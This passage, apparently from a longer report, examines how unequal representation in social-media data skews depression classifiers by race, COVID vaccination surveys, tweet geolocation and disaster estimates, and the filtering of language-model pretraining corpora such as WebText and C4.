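| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Equalised-odds gap (0 is equal) | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Women of colour have by far the lowest score in the smaller dataset and the highest in the larger one. Their small share of the data does not explain this reversal well, because minorities were even more under-represented in the larger dataset. With so few people of colour in either dataset, chance may account for much of it. The reported margins of error are narrow, but they come from resampling the same users many times, which cannot make up for having few of them.

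F1 also depends on how common depression is in a group, because precision falls when true cases are rare, as it did with hateful tweets. Some of the low scores could therefore come from having few depressed people of colour in the test data. The equalised-odds gap does not depend on how common depression is, and it also shows unequal treatment.

Giving all four groups equal weight in the training data barely narrowed the equalised-odds gap, from 0.13 to 0.12. A related measure based on only one of the two error rates improved more, from 0.18 to 0.12. But F1 rose by only 0.03 for men of colour, about the size of its margin of error, and fell by at least 0.09 for the other three groups, so most of the gain in equality came from worse performance on those groups. Part of that loss may be due to having less data, because equalising the groups presumably meant dropping many White users.

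In another experiment, Aguirre and colleagues drew the same number of users from each group and gradually enlarged the training set. The classifier still made more errors on people of colour than on White users, so unequal numbers did not account for the whole gap. Adding data improved scores for every group. Scores for the smallest groups kept rising even after all their members were in the training set and only tweets from other groups were being added.

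The features may have been less informative for some groups. In the smaller dataset, depressed users used first-person pronouns more than controls did among White people, but not among people of colour. In the larger dataset, this difference was missing only among men of colour, the group with the lowest score.

All these results rely on inferred demographics. A program guessed each user's race from the words in their tweets, with 82.3% accuracy in its own tests, and the main analysis kept only users for whom it was at least 95% confident. This cutoff may have favoured people who write in a way the program classes as typical of their race. The choice of program also affected which groups appeared under-represented. When the researchers used names instead, for 622 users in the smaller dataset, White users and women went from over-represented to under-represented. Hispanic users were under-represented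 with either method.

### A two-by-two test on Facebook

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by recruiting participants and asking them to report their race, share their Facebook posts and complete the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. After excluding people who had written fewer than 300 words, the researchers had 2,121 participants, 438 of them Black. They then matched Black and White participants by age and gender, which left 434 in each group. The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

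They trained one model on each group and tested each model on people from both groups whose posts were not in its training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual questionnaire scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

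The model trained on White users accounted for about 15% of the variation in White users' scores and less than 2% of the variation in Black users' scores. With 434 people per group, the difference between the two correlations (0.39 and 0.13) is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another pair of models, based on the neural language model BERT, showed the same pattern with lower correlations, and the one trained on Black users had a correlation of only 0.06 for Black users.

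Training on Black users' posts did not fix the failure on Black users, so the lack of their posts in the White-trained model's data cannot be the only reason it failed on them. Nor can the reason be a single rule that favours the majority, one of the three routes to a gap in error rates, because the Black-trained model's data had no majority group. The remaining explanations are too few examples or uninformative features. The test covers only White and Black English speakers who were willing to share their posts, and 76% of them were women.

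In the letter *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) objects that the Black-trained model did better on White users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13), although models usually do best on the population they were trained on. He considers this unexplained and thinks it casts doubt on the results. But with this many participants, a difference of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so it could be chance. The result would also make sense if both groups share some markers of depression that are weaker in Black users' posts. A model trained on those posts would learn the markers imperfectly, but they would still be easier to detect in White users' posts.

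### Why the models may have failed

A larger sample might have helped, because faint patterns are hard for a model to find among more than 2,000 features with only a few hundred people. But the same number of White users was enough to reach 0.39, so a shortage of examples can explain the gap only if Black users' markers are weaker or more varied. They may be more varied, since Black Americans differ a good deal among themselves in education, income, cultural identity and responses to racism, as another letter, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024), points out.

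Some familiar markers of depression did differ by race. White participants used "I", "me" and "my" more the more depressed they were, but Black participants did not. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the missing relationship. Of 23 negative topics that tracked depression in the whole sample, five, including self-criticism and not belonging, did so among White but not Black participants. For the other 18, the difference by race was not significant. This makes it hard to believe that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, which is one possibility Rai and colleagues raise.

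De Freitas suggests that Black users may keep their distress out of public posts. Many people consider mental illness taboo, and for Black Americans depression can be linked to experiences of racism, so they may discuss it only in private. This is plausible, but the Twitter data are some evidence against it, because the pronoun marker was weak among people of colour even though everyone in the depressed group had publicly announced a diagnosis. The evidence is not strong, though, since someone can mention a diagnosis once and otherwise say little about it.

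The markers also depend on what people are writing about, whatever their race. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 students to write about a very sad or a very happy experience. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more often in the sad stories (a correlation of 0.15) but not in the happy ones (−0.05). If Black users post less about bad experiences, their posts would give a model less signal of depression. A 2025 trial, *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, had people with symptoms complete eight writing tasks and found no feature that consistently tracked depression. Neither study compared racial groups.

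Depression may not be much easier to detect in private speech than in public posts. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found an average accuracy of 84% for structured clinical interviews but only 70% for open conversations between patients and therapists. Direct questions about mood may improve accuracy more than privacy does.

The fault could also lie in the questionnaire. Psychologist Ryan Boyd says in Sujata Gupta's Science News article *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that standard depression questionnaires may not work well for some groups, such as Black men. But Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found the PHQ-9 measures depression the same way across racial groups. Even if Black participants understated their symptoms, the correlation would fall only if some understated them much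 more than others. If everyone's score were two points too low, the model could rank people just as well.

Timing is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks and Facebook posts can go back years. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* (2023) notes that African Americans have recent-onset depression less often than White Americans but long-lasting depression more often. Old posts should therefore, if anything, be a better guide to current scores for Black users than for White users.

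Weak or varied markers in public posts seem the most likely cause, but distinguishing this from reluctance to disclose would require a larger sample and both public and private writing from the same people. In a news release republished by Medical Xpress as *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024), Rai said that diverse, representative data are among the most critical needs before clinical use. Her experiment suggests that such data may not be enough to solve the problem, though they may be necessary to discover it.

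### Tests with language models

Both letters argue that BERT was too weak a model to settle the matter. De Freitas notes that it was trained on books and Wikipedia, whereas newer models were trained on far more varied text, and probably on more text by Black writers. Wang adds that Rai and colleagues used BERT's output without fine-tuning the model for the task.

The closest later test used clinical interviews rather than posts. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared a fine-tuned mental-health model with GPT-4o-mini, a small general language model. Only 21 White, 9 African American and 3 Hispanic participants in the data were depressed. The fine-tuned model detected depression in 71% of the depressed White participants, 46% of the African American ones and none of the Hispanic ones.

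Worst-group training, which minimises the largest group error, raised the figure to 88% for Hispanic participants and 74% for African Americans but lowered it to 63% for White participants. However, only about a quarter of the Hispanic participants the new model flagged were depressed. These percentages are averages over repeated runs, and in any single run one Hispanic participant more or fewer changes the result by 33 points.

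GPT-4o-mini needed only one labelled example from the interviews. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on depressed and non-depressed participants. Guessing would score 0.50.

| | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The language model did best on African Americans, the reverse of the Facebook result. This fits the idea that the public setting was part of the problem, but a stronger model, a different measure of success or chance, with only nine participants, could also explain it. Instructing the model to treat everyone equally did not consistently reduce the racial gaps.

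Different language models also give different ratings to the same patient. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with various prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. On average, two raters that were each reasonably accurate overall gave conflicting results for 40% of the participants when deciding whom to flag. A fairness result for one model and prompt may therefore not hold for another.

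Some newer tests change only the author's stated identity. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, removes demographic cues from mental-health posts and then adds 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. A model that changes its answer is reacting to the stated identity. But a model could pass this test and still miss depression in Black users' posts, because the test doesn't change how the author writes about distress.

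Language models may also represent depression too uniformly across cultures. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) found that models prompted in English did poorly at reproducing known cultural differences in the symptoms people report. Prompting in local languages helped somewhat, but the models still ranked symptoms in much the same order for every culture. None of these studies repeats the two-by-two test on social media posts with a current language model.

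### Current use and missed cases

Companies began selling automated monitoring before researchers had tested how well it worked for different racial groups. Aguirre and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Bark, a parental monitoring app, already used computational methods to track mental health, and that dashboards based on similar methods were starting to reach patients and clinicians. Facebook has used related methods to find users at risk of suicide. Public-health officials have tested programs that scan posts for rises in depression across a population.

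Evidence for clinical use is still limited. A 2026 review, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models to Screen for Depressive Disorders*, lists ten studies. Four tested a model on a different kind of data from its training data, and two described a model's specific errors. Most of the ten used interviews or other speech, so they provide little evidence about screening from posts.

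The correlations in the Facebook study give a rough idea of how many cases such screening would miss. Suppose that a tenth of each group is depressed, that a clinic contacts the tenth of each group with the highest predicted scores, and that both predicted and actual scores follow a bell curve. The clinic would reach about 26 of every 100 depressed White users, for whom the correlation is 0.39, and about 14 of every 100 depressed Black users, for whom it is 0.13. Picking people at random would reach 10 of every 100 in either group. Screening would miss most depressed people in both groups, and for Black users it would be only slightly better than random selection.

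People whose depression is missed may be treated later or not at all. The harm is greatest if screening replaces a doctor's questions, because people with low scores could then lose a way of getting care. If screening only supplements those questions, the people it misses are no worse off than before, but most of the extra help goes to a group that is already more likely to receive treatment. In population monitoring, missed cases could also make depression look rarer among Black Americans than it is and divert services away from them.

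## Public-health and disaster estimates drawn from platform users

Officials who use social media to track an illness or find storm damage need an estimate for a whole population, so each group's share of the data matters. If a group or an area seldom appears in the data, officials may send help elsewhere.

Researchers can rarely measure the error in such estimates, because the true figure is usually unknown. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States is an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given.

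### The Facebook vaccination survey

In April 2020, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group began a daily survey about COVID-19. Facebook invited a random sample of its active adult users, and in early 2021 about 250,000 people a week responded. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared this and two other online surveys with the CDC's figures.

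| Survey | Recruitment | Responses | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Facebook news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to sampled households | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet access | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

The CDC's count could be slightly wrong. If it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 percentage points. The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's interval was too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of including the true rate.

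Even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented among the Facebook respondents by nearly 20 percentage points. Black and Asian adults' shares of the respondents were about half their shares of the population. In the surveys, people without a degree were less likely to have had a dose, which explains part of the overestimate.

Much of the survey's skew in education and age seems to have arisen when people decided whether to respond, not when they joined Facebook. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) estimate from Facebook's advertising tools that 44% of its active adult users in the United States had less than a college education, compared with 39% of all adults. Among survey respondents, the figure was 20%. People aged 18 to 24 made up 20% of users and 12% of adults, but only 4% of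 respondents.

### How 250,000 answers can be worth fewer than ten

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity for the difference between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person responds (1 if they do, 0 if they don't) and their answer. *f* is the fraction of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer, which measures how much it varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no question, σ is highest when the population is evenly split, at 0.5.

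The identity follows from algebra, so it is exact as long as people answer truthfully. The error equals the covariance between responding and the answer, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviation of responding times the standard deviation of the answer. The standard deviation of responding is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the middle term, √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

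Suppose that 250,000 of 255 million adults respond and that ρ is 0.005. Then *f* is about 0.001 and the middle term is about 31.9, so

error = 0.005 × 31.9 × σ ≈ 0.16σ.

If half of all adults have had a dose, the survey will be wrong by 8 percentage points. A simple random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so the random sample with the same error has

*n* = 1 / 0.16² ≈ 39 people.

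This is the survey's effective sample size. In this example, even a correlation as small as 0.005 means that vaccinated adults are about 1.4 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated ones (114 in every 100,000, compared with 82).

The real survey did worse, with an error of 17 percentage points. Since σ cannot exceed 0.5, that error implies an effective sample size of at most (0.5 / 0.17)², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues estimated that it was below 10 in April 2021.

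More responses of the same kind would not have corrected the estimate. If vaccinated adults remained 1.4 times as likely to respond, about 58% of respondents would be vaccinated whether the survey had 250,000 responses or a million. (The correlation would rise as the sample grew.) But the usual margin of error would shrink from 0.2 points to 0.1. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data make people more confident in a wrong answer.

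Under the identity, the effective sample size for a given correlation depends on the fraction of the population sampled, not the number of people. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The vaccination example has a correlation of the same size but samples only 0.1% of adults, so its effective sample size is about a tenth as large.

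### Rankings, trends and untrue answers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the survey, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but object that they designed it to detect sudden changes and compare places, not to estimate national totals. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill in their community tracked official case counts well.

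The survey was also much better at ranking states than at estimating the national rate. Using simulated random samples, Reinhart and Tibshirani found that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would take nearly 4,000 people for 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues also found that the rankings improved. Their rank correlation with the CDC's figures rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May (1 is a perfect match).

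The survey's May results could therefore have been of some help to an agency choosing which states most needed vaccination clinics, but they could have badly misled one judging whether a state was close to herd immunity, because an error of 10 points can matter a great deal near that threshold.

Changes over time are harder to estimate than rankings. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a population with two equal halves, one of which is twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond to a survey. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true rate. As the true rate rises from 15% to 60%, the estimate rises from 18% to 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, even though neither half's response rate has changed.

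The real error also grew, from a few points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani think this growth is compatible with a fairly stable bias. Bradley and colleagues treat it as a warning that even the estimated changes were wrong. The example supports both views, since the survey gets the direction of the trend right but overstates the increase by a fifth.

Some of the error may come from untrue answers rather than a skewed sample. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. The Axios–Ipsos wording may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly, but Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility and know of no direct test. If they are right, part of the error is measurement bias, which a more representative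 sample would not remove.

Surveys unrelated to Facebook also often overestimated vaccination rates. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and of the 29 surveys that differed significantly from the official rate, 24 overestimated it.

### What reweighting can correct

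Reweighting can correct some of these errors. Suppose 40% of adults are graduates, and 75% of graduates and 50% of other adults are vaccinated. The true vaccination rate is 60%. If graduates make up 80% of respondents, the survey's estimate will be 70%, but weighting graduates back to 40% brings the estimate back to 60%.

Weights cannot correct for differences in who responds within a group. Suppose instead that vaccinated people in both education groups are 1.5 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. The raw estimate becomes 77%, and weighting by education lowers it only to 69%. The remaining 9-point error comes from a trait the weights do not include, such as trust in doctors.

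Weighting by age or education was not enough to correct the American surveys. The Facebook survey was weighted by age and gender but not by education or race. Household Pulse was weighted by all four, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may have had the wrong balance of political parties, which neither survey included in its weighting.

Weighting corrected even less in India, where Facebook and academic partners ran a version of the same survey. Yang and colleagues compared its respondents with census figures for Indian adults.

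| | Respondents | After weighting | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16% | 34% | 48% |
| Less than a college education | 26% | 26% | 87% |
| Rural | 27% | 25% | 69% |

The weights used only age and gender, so they did not correct the sample's imbalances in education or location. They did not fully correct the gender imbalance either. Facebook took gender from users' profiles, which may not match the survey answers because Indian families often share phones and accounts and some people misstate their gender on public profiles.

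In India, a survey of platform users drew about 25,000 responses a week but overestimated first-dose vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. Its median effective sample size was 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week closely matched the census after weighting by age, gender, education, rural residence and other traits, but its estimates were still 14 points too high on average. A sample can therefore match the population's demographics and still give a poor estimate.

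Weighting posts is harder than weighting a survey, because users seldom state their age or gender. In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) used a model that works in 32 languages to infer both from users' names, short biographies and profile pictures. They then estimated the probability that a person of a given age and gender in each country was on Twitter.

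For example, if 5% of young men in a country are on Twitter, each young male user represents 20 young men in the population. If 1% of older women are on Twitter, each older female user represents 100. A region with 1,000 young male users and 200 older female users would then have an estimated 20,000 people in each group. The researchers did not know the actual percentages, so they estimated them by comparing Twitter counts with census totals across regions.

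They tested the method on 3.2 million users in Europe by hiding one region's population at a time and predicting it from the others.

| Information used | Average error in a region's population |
|---|---|
| Number of Twitter users | 88% |
| Number by inferred age or by inferred gender | About 60% |
| Number by inferred age and gender together | 54% |
| The same, plus census counts by age and gender | 33% |

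The 33% result also used a different equation form, and Wang, Hale and colleagues advise care in comparing it with the others. The fall from 88% to 54% is better evidence that inferred demographics help. It is also impressive given how poorly the model predicted age, with an average F1 score of only 0.43 across four age bands in the multilingual test, compared with 0.92 for gender.

When the researchers withheld a whole country's data, the best method's error rose to 81%, so a correction learned in some countries may be of little use in another. The test also covered only the number of people in a region, not their characteristics, such as how many had the flu.

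### Guessing where people are

A relief agency also needs to know where users are, but only 1–2% of tweets carry coordinates, according to *The Effect of Population and "Structural" Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, 2017). People who share coordinates are not typical users. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found that the most urban county in the Atlanta area supplied more than its share of tweets with coordinates, while most other counties in the area supplied less. Social media users under 50 are more likely than older users to tag their location.

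Many systems therefore estimate locations. Johnson and colleagues tested two common methods on US data from 2014 and 2015. The text method learns which words people use in which places and uses this to estimate where a tweet came from. The network method finds pairs of users who mention each other and estimates that a user lives near the contacts whose locations are already known.

People in rural counties make up 15% of the population but supplied 9% of the tweets for the text method (a representation ratio of 0.6) and 5.2% of the users for the network method (0.35). The researchers changed the mix of training data and measured the percentage of guesses that fell within 100 kilometres of the true location.

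| Training data | Text, urban | Text, rural | Network, urban | Network, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 23.0% | 9.9% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Matched to the population | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 39.2% |
| Urban only | 27.6% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
| Rural only | 5.0% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

Oversampling did not close the gap for the text method. Even when trained only on rural tweets, it located 17.9% of them correctly, up from 9.9% but still below the usual version's 23.0% for urban tweets. Doubling the amount of training data did not change this. The scarcity of rural data therefore explains some of the disadvantage, but not all of it.

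Johnson and colleagues suggest several other causes. Tweets from the most urban counties contain about 25% more words tied to a particular place than tweets from the most rural ones. Words used everywhere lead the method to predict cities, where there are more users. The method also treats local words as informative over the same distance everywhere, although the name of a rural school's team may be familiar across a much larger area than the name of a city school's team.

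Matching the training data to the population reversed the accuracy gap for the network method, making its guesses more accurate for rural users than for urban ones. However, the method cannot locate most users, and after the change it produced guesses for only 12.4% of urban users and 9.5% of rural ones. Multiplying these shares by the accuracy of the guesses gives about 2.6% of all urban users and 3.7% of all rural users correctly located, compared with 3.4% and 1.7% under the usual training mix. Scarce rural data therefore seem to have caused most of the gap for this method, perhaps because most rural users' contacts are also rural.

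Developers who look only at overall accuracy have little reason to make this correction, which lowered the network method's overall accuracy from 25.0% to 22.2%. The text method reached its best overall accuracy, 21.0%, when the researchers removed a quarter of the rural training data, and its rural accuracy was then 6.8%. *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (2019) recommends macro averaging, which makes poor results in small places easier to see by giving every category the same weight, however many users it has.

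The errors also worsen the shortage of rural tweets. With the usual training mix, the text method would correctly place about 4.5 times as many tweets per urban resident as per rural resident. If an urban and a rural district had the same population and damage, and an agency divided 100 generators between them in proportion to those tweets, the urban district would get about 82. No agency is known to have used so crude a rule, but officials who judge need from a map of tweets could make the same mistake.

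Johnson and colleagues point out that being hard to locate can protect people's privacy. That is a benefit when someone uses the method for surveillance, but not when an ambulance service uses it.

Adjusting for demographics has worked better for some health estimates. Johnson and colleagues cite work by Culotta, whose models predicted public-health measures from tweets more accurately after he balanced the data by race and gender within each county. Such adjustments are impossible where there are hardly any tweets. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* suggests using tweets to prioritise public-health campaigns. It collected about 30 million tweets over two months in 2018, but only 1,069 of 3,232 US counties met its minimum of 20 tweets a day on at least 35 days.

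Los Angeles County supplied nearly 1.5 million of those tweets, or about one for every seven residents. Dickson County in Tennessee, which met the minimum, supplied 875, or one for every 59. An agency that ranked counties by such data would have no estimate for two thirds of them, and could easily assume that counties with few tweets had little need.

### Tweets and hurricanes

Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012, was the most tweeted-about event up to that time. Damage and tweets broadly coincided. *A storm of tweets followed Superstorm Sandy's path*, in Science News, describes an analysis of almost 10 million tweets, which found that tweets about damage were associated with the amount of financial support paid out afterwards.

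Data that match well overall can still leave out particular places. *Far far away in far rockaway* reports that some of the areas Sandy affected most were under-represented on Twitter. It follows residents of Far Rockaway, a New York neighbourhood vulnerable to storms because of its location and its residents' economic circumstances.

The best evidence on poverty and age comes from the week before the storm. In *Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2019) counted 16,913 tweets about Sandy that included coordinates, posted from 22 to 28 October in 628 counties, and divided each county's count by its population. They compared these rates with an index of social vulnerability that combines 14 measures, including poverty, unemployment, the share of residents aged 65 or over, limited English and households without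 a car.

People in more vulnerable counties, who would probably find it harder to cope with the approaching storm, tweeted less about it, even after the researchers took account of rainfall, population density and distance from the coast. Tweets did reflect physical danger, since people in counties near the coast tweeted more.

The index combines poverty and age, so it cannot separate their effects. The counties averaged only 27 tweets each, and a county's average does not show which of its residents posted. The lower count may also reflect differences in preparation, since many tweets before the storm were about preparing and poorer people may have been less able to do so. Wang, Lam and colleagues cite a separate study that found more Sandy tweets in communities with larger shares of young, male and educated people, which is at least consistent with this result.

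Missing posts matter more if people use social media to call for help. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, more victims sought help through social media than through the overloaded 911 line, according to a report that Wang, Lam and colleagues cite. That comparison does not include the ages or incomes of the people who posted, so it cannot show whether older or poorer victims were less likely to be seen.

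None of these hurricane studies shows that a skew in tweets misdirected aid. Wang, Lam and colleagues measured tweets before landfall, not damage or relief. The link between tweets and payments after Sandy cannot show this either, because payments do not measure need. If poor neighbourhoods both tweeted less and received less than their losses warranted, tweets and payments would still match closely, though both would understate the losses. A direct test would need data on the damage to each area, the aid it received, and whether officials used tweets to decide where to send aid.

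## Choosing the text that language models learn from

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text far too large for anyone to read. Developers choose the sources, and automatic filters then discard much of the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its developers started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 570 gigabytes left after filtering and removing duplicates.

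Both the sources and the filters affect how much of each group's writing gets in.

### Pages that Reddit users voted up

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model for which OpenAI built a corpus called WebText. To avoid junk on the open web, the team collected only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. It treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the links ran to December 2017, and the team left out Wikipedia and pages not in English.

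Reddit users chose the pages in WebText, but other people wrote most of them. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public copy of WebText, and found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The four largest sources were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. WebText therefore contained a lot of professional journalism and probably little text resembling what Reddit users write to each other.

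The people who could vote were not typical of the public. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016, when 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal compared with 19% conservative. The site's American audience is now more balanced by sex and age. Pew's 2026 figures imply that about 54% of its adult users in the United States are men and roughly a third are under 30, though graduates are still over-represented. These figures cover everyone who uses the site, not just the smaller number who post links and vote on them.

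Reddit influenced GPT-3 as well as GPT-2. A larger version of WebText supplied 22% of GPT-3's training data. OpenAI also used pages like those in WebText as examples of good writing for the filter it applied to Common Crawl.

### Posts from Reddit, X, Facebook and Instagram

Developers can also train on the posts themselves. Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI companies. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was considering whether to renew a $60 million agreement with Google, whose AI search answers were taking away some of Reddit's visitors. Reddit's share price later fell 21% after the company announced no new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). By 2024, X was using public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, unless users opted out.

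Meta draws on both Facebook and Instagram. Scripps News' *Meta AI image tool can use public Instagram posts* (2026) describes an image model that can use content from every public Instagram profile whose owner has not opted out. New terms in October 2026 widened Meta's use of personal data for AI, but people in the European Union and Britain can object to some uses, as Cole (2026) explains in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*. The Ukrainian outlet Texty reports in *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* that, for business accounts, Meta's expanded rights include material from linked websites.

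Companies that train language models disclose little about how much of their training data consists of social media posts, or whose posts they use, so outsiders cannot calculate a representation ratio for any group.

Meta defends its use of European posts partly as a way to avoid representation bias, arguing that without them its models would handle Europeans' languages, dialects, humour and local references less well. This is plausible, since training on Nigerian tweets clearly improved hate-speech detection in Nigeria. But the gain could be much smaller for a large model already trained on much European text.

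Meta's use of the posts may be unlawful even if it improves representation. Sina's *Meta(META.US)因使用个人数据训练AI模型收到欧盟11起投诉* reports that the privacy group noyb filed 11 complaints against an earlier version of the plan, arguing that training on personal data without consent might break EU law. Norway's data protection authority says that users can opt out but can hardly ever be sure it has worked, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

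Letting people opt out can skew the data. Suppose that half of a country's users are over 50, and that 30% of them opt out, compared with 10% of younger users. Older users' share of the available accounts would fall from 50% to 44%. This is a fairly small distortion to accept in return for giving people a choice, but it means that consent and proportionate representation can conflict.

### Language identification

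To build most English corpora, developers first run a program that estimates the probability that each page is in English, then remove every page below a chosen cut-off. C4, a widely used corpus from 2020, includes only pages with a probability of at least 99%, whereas some later teams used a different program and set the cut-off at 50% or 65%.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested four language identification programs and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify its topic, its country and, for sites by individuals, the author's occupation. They then ran all ten on another page from the same site. When they discarded the 5% of pages that scored lowest on CLD2, one of the language programs, pages from East Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe.

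Some of the removed East Asian pages were about products and contained little ordinary prose. But pages from Asia had the lowest language scores even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. The programs misclassified unfamiliar names of people, products and places as another language, and they gave low scores to pages that mixed English with languages such as Chinese. A country's wealth did not significantly predict its scores.

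The study probably understates the problem because its starting collection excluded pages that one of the programs had rated below 50%. Language identification can also remove some African American English (AAE) before any other filter runs.

### Block lists

A block list removes every document that contains a forbidden word, whatever the word means in context. C4's list came from a project to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Applying the list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

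Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the removed documents and found that only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other documents dealt with medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

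They also used Blodgett and colleagues' Twitter-based dialect model to estimate what the list did to each variety of English.

| Most likely variety | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The target population matters less here than usual, because the comparison is between the same collection before and after filtering with the block list. The filtering clearly reduced the share of African American English (AAE). Some of the lost documents may have been pornographic or abusive, but the list could not distinguish those from a friendly conversation containing a swear word.

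Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list and three other filters on recent web pages. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. These percentages are this high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they are a poor guide to how often the list removes ordinary text.

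The filters behaved differently. C4's list flagged 99% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier used for another corpus, Dolma, flagged only 8%. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. In a sample of 500 sentences, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. All these results concern text that mentions a group, whether or not a member of that group wrote it.

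### Quality filters

A quality filter is an automatic rule or classifier that selects which documents to keep. Some filters use simple rules about length and repetition, while others compare each page with reference texts that the developers consider good.

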